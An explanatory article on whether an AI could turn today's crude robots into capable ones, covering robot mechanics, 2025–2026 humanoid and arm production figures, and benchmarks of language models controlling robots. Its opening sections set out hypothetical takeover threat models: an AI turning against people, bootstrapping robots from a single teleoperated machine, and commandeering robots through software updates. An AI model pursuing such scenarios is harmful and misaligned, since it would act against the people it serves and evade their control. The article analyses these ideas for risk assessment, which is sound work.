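# Could an AI turn today's crude robots into capable ones?

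## Why robot quality matters to the argument about AI risk

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly arms bolted to the floor, and newer kinds drive, walk or carry goods around warehouses. Few of them can do what an ordinary person does with two hands and a toolbox. This matters because some researchers fear that a future AI could turn against people and win. Such an AI would still run on chips that need electricity and cooling, and people build and repair nearly all the equipment that supplies both. How much this need for human labor protects people depends partly on how good robots are and how quickly an AI could improve them.

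Mining quartz, splicing power lines and etching chips all require a physical body, and today's robots do these jobs badly or not at all. Sceptics find this reassuring, because an AI that killed people off or lost their cooperation would soon lose its power supply. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter Understanding AI that few if any robots had the dexterity to mend overhead lines and buried fibre-optic cables or to replace failing servers. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. In it, Lee gives examples of work in awkward places, such as a mine in Chile, the top of a telephone pole and a crawl space. A robot may manage 99% of such a job and still need a person there for the rest, and these places are spread across the world. Lee also expects knowledge to be lost. If everyone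 in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the chip factories.

The same worry has an economic version. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* treats intelligence and physical capacity as complements, so more of one is worth little without the other. A smarter controller can tune a production line, but the line still needs better robots, whose capabilities do not double every six months.

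The AI in these arguments is usually more capable than any that exists, and is called either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI has many definitions. OpenAI's, which Cotra quotes in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A narrower definition is more useful for discussing robots. It defines AGI as an AI able to do essentially all the work a person can do remotely. Damon Binder (2026) uses this definition in *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, and follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. Neither of Binder's definitions mentions a body, but people already fly drones and perform surgery from a distance, so he infers that an AI that had mastered all remote work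 could also learn to run most machines. He concedes that one could write the definition to exclude operating machines.

### The bootstrapping reply

The answer to the sceptics is that crude robots might be enough to start with, because they could make better machines, which could then make better ones still. This process is called bootstrapping. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argued that an AI could destroy humanity and itself without any robots. To carry on afterwards, however, it would need robots that could run things without people. It would have to use robots to build these robots, and Turchin named chip factories as the main difficulty.

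Commenters on the post argued about how little hardware an AI could start with. One suggested a single robot, a roomful of equipment and a roof of solar panels. Another doubted this would work, because the robot and the panels would wear out long before they could produce new chips or panels. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes then described an otherwise empty Earth with one server running an AGI, a solar cell and one teleoperated robot, controlled remotely by the AGI instead of a person. The robot builds a "janky" second robot from old car parts, the two build a third and a fourth, and the four work up to eight. Byrnes agreed that just one robot would not get much done. The doubter mostly accepted this scenario, but objected that each generation of copies would lose reliability and finesse, and that the work would wear down the original robot.

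What robots can achieve by building more robots depends heavily on how well each copy works compared with its builder. If every robot builds one more in each round, one robot becomes 2ⁿ after *n* rounds, which is 1,024 after ten rounds and about a million after twenty. But if each new robot works only 90% as well as its builder, then after ten generations the newest has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the first one's ability, and the line has probably lost the ability to build anything well before that. If each robot works a little better than its builder, ability grows with each generation instead. Both calculations are simplified, since scrap runs out and computer chips can't be made from scrap metal with hand tools.

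### Three claims that need different evidence

People who give the bootstrapping reply often run together three claims, and someone could reasonably accept one and reject the others.

The control claim is that an AI could get much more out of robots that already exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this claim in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They judge that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. RAND, an American policy research institute, has warned that a software update could put millions of robots in the service of a hostile AI. Testing the control claim means keeping a robot's body the same and changing what controls it. Cotra asks whether robots are held back by "bad bodies" or "bad brains" and leans towards brains. Lee puts more weight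 on the body, pointing to the touch sensors in a human hand and to the economics of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down.

The design claim is that an AI could invent better robots. Skill at controlling robots is weak evidence for this; a good racing driver, similarly, may know little about engines. The claim depends on whether computer-designed machines work once built, and on whether the missing parts, such as a durable artificial fingertip, require ordinary engineering or new science. Binder expects ordinary engineering to be enough.

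The self-sufficiency claim is that robots could maintain and expand the whole industry behind the AI without human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes forecasting this milestone instead of AGI. Reaching it depends on mines, supply chains and large numbers of machines, so a good robot design alone does not show that an AI could be self-sufficient. Cotra notes that an AI might have every skill it needed and still fail because people had kept the job of maintaining power stations for themselves and too few robots were available to take over.

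Industry could also boom even if the self-sufficiency claim is false. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to begin with human workers directed by AI and only later shift to robot factories. Some routes to harm don't need robots either. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, lists recruiting human allies alongside teleoperating machines. But capable robots would remove a check on physical harm. At present, such harm is mostly carried out by people, and the most dangerous acts need several of them to agree, as *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out.

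### How a robot picks up a bottle

To judge the control claim and the design claim, readers need to know what the parts of a robot do. The example here is an arm reaching for a half-litre bottle of water on a table.

A camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel. The controller, also called a policy, is the software that turns what a robot senses into movements. It has to find an object, such as a bottle, in that grid and estimate how far away it is, usually with help from a second camera or a depth sensor. In an older factory cell, the controller is little more than a list of positions that a programmer entered in advance. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained on robot data to turn images and instructions directly into movements. A coding agent, a language model that acts by writing and running code, can also control a robot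 arm.

All of these end in commands to the joints. The arm is a chain of rigid links, and six joints are generally enough to put the gripper in any position and orientation within easy reach. Software calculates the joint angles needed to put it there, which is called inverse kinematics.

At each joint sits an actuator, a motor or similar part that moves it. Electric motors spin fast and push weakly, while a shoulder needs to turn slowly and push hard. Suppose the arm weighs 6 kilograms, with its centre of mass 30 centimetres from the shoulder, and holds the half-kilogram bottle 60 centimetres out. Gravity then twists the shoulder with a turning force, or torque, of

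6 × 9.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 21 newton-metres.

A small motor might give 0.3 newton-metres of torque at 3,000 turns a minute. The reducer, a precision gearbox, lowers the speed and raises the torque. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint gets 30 newton-metres at 30 turns a minute, or about 24 newton-metres if friction takes a fifth, which is just enough for the load of 21. Most of that load comes from the arm itself and only about 3 newton-metres from the bottle, so designers care a lot about the weight of motors and gears.

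The end effector is the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm. With two flat fingers, friction has to hold the bottle up. The bottle won't slip if 2*μN* is at least its weight of 4.9 newtons, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *N* is the force from each finger. On dry plastic, with *μ* at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is wet and *μ* drops to 0.2, each finger must press with about 12 newtons, which may buckle a thin bottle.

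A sensor in each joint measures its actual angle, the controller compares that with the target, and the motor gets more current where the arm lags behind. This repeated cycle of moving, measuring and correcting is called closed-loop control. The joint loop typically runs hundreds or thousands of times a second, and it needs to be accurate, because an error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder shifts a gripper 60 centimetres away by about a millimetre. A slower loop uses the camera to set a new target when the bottle moves. Large AI models are too slow for the fast loop, so recent systems combine high-level reasoning with fast low-level control, as Binder describes. Most grippers have almost no sense of touch, so they lack a third loop, through the fingertips, that would catch the bottle as it began to slip.

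When a robot drops a bottle, the controller may have misjudged the distance, the gears may have had some play in them, or the fingers may have sent no signal that the bottle was slipping. Someone watching a video of the failure cannot tell which. Teleoperation helps to separate these causes because a person controls the same body in place of the usual controller. In 1945, Central Research Laboratories contracted to develop a remote manipulator for Argonne National Laboratory, so that staff could handle highly radioactive material from outside a sealed chamber. If a human driver succeeds at a task, the body is good enough for it. A failure is harder to interpret because the driver sees through a camera, feels little or nothing and may be fighting a delay, so the body may be capable of more than teleoperation shows.

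A humanoid repeats the same chain of parts in dozens of joints and also has to keep its balance. Silicon Chip's *Humanoid Robots, Part 1* (2025) says the word has no strict definition, but it usually means a robot with two arms, a torso and a head, and usually legs. Humanoids are attractive because buildings and equipment already suit a body of that shape.

### A ladder of physical work

"Robots can do factory work" could mean that an arm can stack identical metal sheets or that a machine can take over any job on the factory floor. Steel For Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains* arranges robot work on a spectrum, from fully programmed, repetitive motion to the work of plumbers and power-line workers. Binder sorts jobs in heavy industry into factory work, outdoor work and repair. Together, the two schemes suggest five levels of robot capability.

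1. Scripted motion in a fixed cell. An arm takes identical sheets off a conveyor and stacks them. Every sheet arrives in the same place, so the arm could nearly work blind.
2. Simple handling in varied places. A wheeled robot carries bins through a busy warehouse, or an arm picks up assorted objects. Positions change from one moment to the next, but the movements stay easy and a mistake costs little.
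3. Most factory work. This takes in fitting parts together, feeding machines, packing mixed goods and coping when something jams. Engineers can still rearrange the building and the product to suit the robot.
4. Installation and repair. A plumber or line worker first has to find out what is wrong, then reach it, often in a cramped space and sometimes by feel. Hardly any two jobs are alike.
5. Running a whole industrial base. Mines, power stations, chip factories and the plants that make the robots all have to keep going, with nobody to call when one of them stops.

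Outdoor construction falls partly on rung 3 and partly on rung 4. Digging foundations and raising a steel frame are coarse, heavy work, while fitting the pipes and cables inside is more like repair.

Binder also estimated how much labour each kind of work takes. He started from American data on what industries buy from each other, replaced the workers with chips and robots, and looked at the tasks in an economy devoted to producing more of itself. More than half of these tasks either vanish or could be done remotely. About 6% involve operating vehicles and other machines, 8% involve reading instruments or inspecting things, and 33% require movement and manual skill. Factory jobs make up half of that manual work, outdoor jobs 32%, and maintenance and repair 18%. These shares are rough because he classed whole occupations, though factory workers also repair machines, and he says he did not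 grade the construction tasks individually.

By this count, repair is only about 6% of all the labour, but a plant that could do everything except repair itself would stop at its first serious breakdown.

The rungs grade a robot's body and controller together, so new software alone can move a robot up, and the control claim is a prediction that it will. The design claim matters most for the rungs that existing bodies cannot reach with any controller. Rung 5, the self-sufficiency claim, requires enough machines in enough places as well as skill. Every rung also requires sustained work. A video of a robot fitting one part shows that the movement is possible, but a factory needs a robot that can do it all day and still work the following month.

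## What robots exist at the end of 2026 and what work they do

Most robots people buy are vacuum cleaners. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025. The table shows these estimates alongside each kind's usual work and its rung on the ladder of physical work, from scripted motion in a fixed cell (rung 1) to running a whole industrial base (rung 5).

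| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Usual work | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | Mostly vacuuming floors; some carry goods | Vacuums: none. Goods carriers: rung 2 |
| Drones | about 16 million | Filming, surveying, attacking targets in war | Mostly none |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | Welding, stacking and assembly, especially of cars and electronics | Rung 1, and some rung 3 jobs in specially arranged cells |
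| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | Inspection, security, surveillance | Mostly none |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | Shows, research, early factory trials | Rung 1 in shows, rung 2 in most factory trials |

The ladder grades manual work, but most of these machines have no hands. A robot vacuum can find its way around an unfamiliar flat but can't pick a sock off the floor. Quadrupeds do useful work without hands, mostly carrying cameras and other sensors around sites. Chinese makers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the market, have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics' prices by more than 90%, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

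Industrial arms do far more manual work than any other kind of robot. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that 5 million were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China.

Some arms do jobs from rung 3, such as loading a machine tool or fitting a windscreen. Engineers have arranged for every part to arrive in the same position, so these arms need little more than the scripted motion of rung 1. The same arms would be close to useless in a plant without that arrangement.

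Wheeled robots that carry goods do most of the paid work on rung 2. Professional service robots are robots that work for businesses outside the production line. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries the federation's figures, puts their 2025 sales at almost 250,000, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. *The global humanoid robot index*, from the news and data site HumanoidMegaHub, describes a warehouse that the Japanese retailer Aeon opened in Kawaguchi in October 2026. More than 90 robots there work at three to four times human productivity, and the warehouse needs 39 fewer workers.

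### How many humanoids there are

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ, partly because sources use different definitions. Fortune (2026) cited the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gave 14,400 for Chinese makers alone, roughly 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. Denain and Rivière gave 16,000.

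The IFR's own figure was much lower, at about 7,000 (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). The federation counted only robots taller than 140 centimetres and meant for professional work, a category that excludes research and entertainment. Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling humanoids, is about 130 centimetres tall, so it doesn't qualify.

Humanoid robot shipments have grown fast in 2026 by every count. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, recorded more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reported nearly 25,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cited a count of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone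 had shipped over 30,000.

HumanoidMegaHub reports that Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, which took the total for 2026 past 38,000. That means makers shipped more than twice as many humanoids in nine months as in all of 2025.

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, supplied about three-quarters of the first-half total. AgiBot supplied 9,700 robots and Unitree just over 7,000. American firms are far behind. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune.

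These estimates roughly agree with AgiBot's own production figure. The company shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026, and its 28.8% share of the third quarter adds about 4,600, for a total of a little over 19,000. AgiBot reported that it had built 20,000 in total by September. The agreement is weak evidence if the analysts got their numbers from AgiBot.

### Three humanoids and an arm

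Humanoids differ widely in price and strength. The Unitree G1 is a small machine popular with universities and show companies, the 1X NEO is a home robot, and UBTECH's Walker S2 is for factories. The table below compares them with an ordinary industrial arm. The details of payload, battery life and hands come from the makers, and the first two prices are launch prices.

The other two prices are averages. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports that UBTECH earned $118 million from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or about $109,000 each, which may include software and support. For arms, IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued a year's installations at $16.7 billion. Divided by the roughly 542,000 robots that Kitson gives for 2024, that is about $31,000 per robot. Grippers, safety fencing and programming can add a good deal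 to that.

| Machine | Price | Payload | Battery life | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | from about $16,000 | about 2 kg per arm | about 2 hours | None on the basic model; three-fingered hands cost extra |
| 1X NEO | about $20,000, or $499 a month | carries about 25 kg | about 4 hours | Five fingers |
| UBTECH Walker S2 | about $109,000 | about 15 kg | about 2 hours of walking; it can swap its own battery | Five fingers |
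| Industrial arm | about $31,000 | a few kilograms to over a tonne, depending on the model | runs on mains power | None; the buyer chooses a gripper or tool |

A G1 could lift a bottle of water but not most boxes of car parts. It would also have to stop to recharge several times a day, while a robot arm on mains power can work three shifts. For the price of one Walker, a factory could buy three average arms, each probably faster at a fixed job.

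The extra money buys a machine that can walk to a different job, but this is useful only if its controller can do that job too. 1X, for example, launched NEO with a plan to have its own staff control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. Price lists also omit how long hands and gearboxes last in daily use, which affects the cost of the work as much as the purchase price does.

### Shows, training data and paid work

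Few of the humanoids sold so far do a worker's job. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. If the last two shares are right, factories and warehouses worldwide received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. Factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months at the 2025 rate.

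Smart Analytics Global's figures look very different. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that the firm put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of humanoid shipments in the first half of the year, up from about 50% a year earlier. The firm also said manufacturing, logistics and warehousing were the industry's main route to larger sales.

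Some of the gap may arise because "commercial" can include robots rented out for performances, such as AgiBot's small X2, which is popular with Chinese rental companies. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how much manual work humanoids do. They also fit better with other evidence. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025, and Denain and Rivière concluded that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

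Factories account for a larger share of humanoid sales revenue than of the robots themselves. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts manufacturing at 17% of that revenue in 2025, compared with 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production. Manufacturing's share of revenue is higher probably partly because a factory humanoid costs several times as much as a small one built for shows.

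Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that service work in parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter increase in humanoid robot shipments. At a theme park in Zhuhai, for example, an AgiBot robot demonstrates a tea ceremony. Venues pay for this work, but it is poor evidence that the same robot could assemble a pump.

Dances and kung fu routines are even weaker evidence, although they look harder. The robot has to keep its balance, which is a real achievement of closed-loop control, but otherwise it follows a sequence that someone prepared in advance. It doesn't have to find an object, judge how slippery it is, or notice that a part is missing. These routines therefore belong on rung 1 of the ladder, with balance added.

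"Data production" means using robots to collect examples for training other robots' controllers. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters special report, describes a centre in the city of Liuzhou with more than 100 humanoids. A dozen trainers in headsets guide some of them through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. The robots are slow and awkward. A novice trainer may get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer gets one in 50.

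Those rates come from robots that people were controlling remotely. Clumsy robot bodies, awkward headsets or a strict standard for what counts as usable may explain them, but the robots' software does not.

The Liuzhou centre also shows why shipments are a poor measure of demand for robot labour. UBTECH won an $18 million tender from the regional government to equip the centre, which hopes to sell its data to factories. Three employees told Reuters that the project relies on subsidies and has no clear path to profit.

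Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that the Chinese industry's hardware was among the best in the world, but that its robots lacked the intelligence for general work and struggled whenever a job departed from the programmed routine. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," said Tang Wenbin, who runs the AI robotics company Yuanli Lingji. These assessments give some support to the control claim, that better software could get much more out of existing bodies, though Tang has a commercial interest in that view because his company works on robot intelligence.

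### Humanoids on production lines

A few humanoids work in factories. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car components, and that another Chinese firm, Galbot, has tested its robots at the battery maker CATL. The typical jobs are moving materials, sorting and inspection. Apart from inspection, this is rung 2 work, and the surroundings are tidier than a busy warehouse.

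In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a new AI model for robots, and reported a more demanding trial at Mercedes-Benz, in which a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success. Picking up assorted parts is rung 2 work and packing mixed goods is rung 3, so the trial reached the simplest kind of ordinary factory work.

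It was a proof of concept, and 96% is still low for a production line. A robot that handles one part a minute at that success rate will fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If it can detect a dropped part and pick it up again, each failure loses a few seconds, but if failures jam the line, a person has to stay nearby all day.

Other trials have similar limits. HumanoidMegaHub reports 98% reliability in factories for AIR, a wheeled humanoid from a Swiss start-up. At one part a minute, that would still mean about ten failures a shift. The figure may also include human help, because people have teleoperated AIR from the start. The farm-equipment maker AGCO has signed a commercial deal for Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, but the robots won't start work at its Kansas factory until 2027.

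Manufacturers are expanding anyway. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, an article for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, argued that mass production had outrun proven demand. Chinese firms have shown they can build humanoids in quantity, but Li is uncertain whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

In October, Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla had started early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont and planned to ship to customers in 2027. The first buyers would use it for industrial work. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year, but would probably need a year or longer to reach that rate.

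A million robots is about 20 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship worldwide in 2026. For now, that figure is only what the line could make, and Tesla has yet to show that Optimus can do a paying customer's work.

### The other machines an AI could use

Humanoids are a tiny fraction of robots, though they get most of the attention in arguments about AI and robots. Denain and Rivière's five categories add up to about 50 million machines for 2025, and only about one in 3,000 was a humanoid. That total includes vacuum cleaners, which can't hold tools. Among just the arms and humanoids, which can grip things or hold a tool, about one in 37 was a humanoid.

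The gap between industrial robots and humanoids is wider for machines already in place. Makers shipped roughly 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026, while factories had about 5 million industrial robots, or around 90 for each of those humanoids. An AI could also use machines not sold as robots, including computer-controlled machine tools, cranes and lorries. Demonstrations of clumsy humanoids are therefore a poor guide to how much physical equipment an AI could direct.

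However, most of this equipment is hard to repurpose. A typical arm is fixed in place inside a cell that engineers built around one job. To give it another job, someone has to change its gripper, supply different parts and perhaps move the whole arm. Mobile robots could bring the parts, but people still do the installation work (rung 4) of unbolting an arm, rewiring it and setting it up somewhere else.

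## How much more a better controller gets from the same robot

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released several stronger language models, and researchers tried them as controllers for robots whose hardware had not changed. This is close to the test the control claim needs. Scores rose sharply within weeks, but the new controllers are slow and expensive, and in the best test on real robot arms they still fail more than half the time.

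Most of these controllers are coding agents. Earlier language models worked with robots mainly as planners. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Its language model could split the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to make each movement. The next year, Google created RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, by further training a language model that could handle images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 could turn a picture and an instruction directly into gripper positions.

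### How a coding agent drives a robot

A coding agent works in a slower loop of looking, writing code and checking. To pick up a bottle of water from a table, it would take roughly these steps.

1. Look. The robot's software sends the model the latest camera images, the joint angles and the measured position of the gripper.
2. Write code. The model finds the bottle in the image and works out where it is in the room, often with a tool that turns a pixel into a point in space. It then writes a few lines of code that send the gripper to, say, 10 centimetres above the cap.
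3. Move. Ordinary robot software calculates the joint angles, and the fast loops in the joints carry out the motion. The language model plays no part in this.
4. Look again. New images and measurements come back.
5. Correct. If the gripper has stopped 2 centimetres too far to the left, the model writes another command. Once the fingers have closed, it may lift the bottle slightly to test the grip.
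6. Save notes. The model records what worked, along with any useful code, in files that it can read before the next attempt.

This is closed-loop control with a very slow outer loop. The model doesn't change between attempts, so everything it learns during the task has to go into the notes. Some tests replace free-form code with a fixed set of commands for moving and gripping, but the loop is the same.

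A vision-language-action model controls the robot without writing code. It uses what it learned from demonstrations and runs fast enough for fairly smooth motion, but it usually needs new demonstrations for an unfamiliar task. A coding agent may take ten seconds or more to make each decision, but it can do arithmetic, read a manual and change its plan when something goes wrong.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a research team led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, gives two examples of this flexibility. Before driving a wheeled robot with two arms, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the manufacturer's documentation, tried out the sensors and wrote its own guide to the machine, noting where the documentation didn't match what it found. On another two-armed robot, it had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the stem couldn't see the opening.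 GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower. Vision-language-action models have little chance to learn this, because the people who record their demonstrations can see the vase themselves and so rarely move a camera.

### The same arms, two months apart

The cleanest comparison comes from Ember-0, a test by the robotics infrastructure company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. The tasks include finding a hidden marker pen, moving a crisp without crushing it and tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later.

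XDOF ran the trials on six workstations, and people labelled the failed grasps and collisions. With 480 attempts for each model, luck would rarely shift the difference by more than about 6 points, so the 21.6-point gain is almost certainly real.

The biggest improvement was in picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done on this test before. Models had already failed to unfold the T-shirt in 143 valid attempts, though the arms were capable of it even without a sense of touch. A failure alone is therefore weak evidence that a robot's body is too crude for a task, as it is with teleoperation.

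A few months earlier, language models could barely control an arm directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested how well models could steer a simulated arm to do kitchen chores, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the chores. In October, the SenseTime team reported giving GPT-6 Astra the same simulated arm and a version of the benchmark that its designers had altered to catch memorised solutions. The model succeeded in 786 of 800 attempts, or 98%.

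That comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because GPT-6 Astra started with notes from earlier practice and had a tool for turning a point in an image into a position in space. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a similar tool, a cursor that reported the distance to whatever was under it, its success rate on ten of the chores rose from 6% to 32%. So a good part of the gap probably came from notes and tools, and the rest from a better model, since the arm was no better.

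### A humanoid in simulation

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on physical arms in October and on a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid was a Unitree G1, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In the firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

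GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time.

The models did much worse at household chores. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

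GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% success rate combines two very different groups of tasks. Four tasks with perfect results account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it rarely succeeds at some of the others. Fitting a part is rung 3 work on the ladder of physical work, the level of most factory jobs, but a simulator test doesn't measure wear, and speed would also matter in a factory.

### What happened on real robots

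The SenseTime team tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robots, so its results show how much of the model's success in simulation carries over to real robots. In simulation, the model used notes it had prepared from demonstrations. It matched or beat the best published result on most of the benchmarks and came close to perfect scores on several. On the real robots, it had no demonstrations, only background information such as joint limits and safety rules and, in some cases, advice on how to do the task.

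With rigid objects, it did nearly as well as in simulation, picking up and placing them in 17 of 18 trials. On one arm, it folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials. A wheeled robot that had to find its way to objects or people succeeded in 9 of 23 trials. In all 11 trials on three different arms, it failed to push a plug into a socket, which takes a precise fit and controlled force.

One pair of arms completed all 14 runs. One of the tasks, putting pens into a holder, took 11 to 14 minutes. The team presented these runs as demonstrations of what GPT-6 Astra can do, so they aren't a fair estimate of how often it succeeds.

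A real Unitree G1 picked up a soft toy and dropped it back on the table in two trials out of three. The successful trials took about 75 and 88 minutes. In the third, the toy fell off the table and the robot, whose legs and waist the team had locked, couldn't retrieve it. In a separate task, the robot walked up to a table in all three trials, taking 8 to 13 minutes each time.

### Getting more out of the same model

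The way a model connects to a robot can matter as much as the model itself. On BEHAVIOR, a simulated benchmark of household activities, GPT-6 Astra completed 1% of tasks when it had to set the angles of the arm joints. When the SenseTime team had the same model set where each of the same robot's grippers should go, and left the angles to ordinary software, it completed 37%.

The team saw a similar effect on a real robot with five-fingered hands. GPT-6 Astra failed to grasp a toy in all three trials using code it had written itself, but succeeded in all three using grasping scripts written by a person. Three trials are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that the hands could grasp the toy.

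A coding agent can also improve control by checking the movements that a faster vision-language-action model proposes and replacing the bad ones. The Chinese robot maker Galbot tried this with a model called π0.5 in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). The table shows three of the paper's simulated tests, each with ten tasks and five attempts per task. The first two rows give success rates, and the last gives a score out of 100 with credit for partial progress.

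| Test | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, two arms with grippers | about 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, one arm with a gripper | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Two robot hands with fingers | 44 | 17 | 62 |

RoboLab mostly involves picking things up and putting them somewhere sensible, which GPT-6 Astra could do on its own. π0.5 had no training on these tasks, so its suggestions may have got in the way. GPT-6 Astra had more trouble controlling fingers. When it worked alone, it sometimes closed them all at once and pushed the object out of reach. π0.5 had learned better movements from 100 demonstrations of each task, and GPT-6 Astra needed to change only about 12% of π0.5's movements to raise the score from 44 to 62.

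In July, Berman and colleagues found that supervision by any of the language models they tried made a vision-language-action model worse at chores it had already learned. Mythos Preview overrode that model's proposals too often. The strongest supervisors did help on new chores that the vision-language-action model couldn't do at all. The September results may differ partly because π0.5 was weak on RoboDojo, which left the supervisor plenty to correct.

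The SenseTime team also ran π0.5 on a wider set of 42 tasks in RoboDojo. It succeeded about 7% of the time alone, and about 6% when GPT-6 Astra set goals without checking the movements. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time, success rose to 26%, and adding notes from demonstrations raised it to 54%. Success improved only when GPT-6 Astra checked the movements, as one would expect if the fast model's main weakness is that its mistakes go uncaught.

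Because coding agents and vision-language-action models can be combined, it matters less for the control claim whether the first will replace the second. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton disagreed, because GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. An AI could use both, and could train the faster vision-language-action model itself.

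### General intelligence or robot training?

New models may be better at controlling robots because they are more intelligent in general, or because their developers trained them on robot control. If general intelligence is enough, any sufficiently capable AI will be able to control robots, whether or not its developers intended it. If training on robot control is necessary, developers could leave it out, although an AI that can train other models might add it.

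The best evidence on this comes from Playground, a company that rates robot controllers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses an index that works much like chess ratings. If one controller rates *d* points higher than another, the odds that it gets the better score on a benchmark are

odds = 10^(*d*/400).

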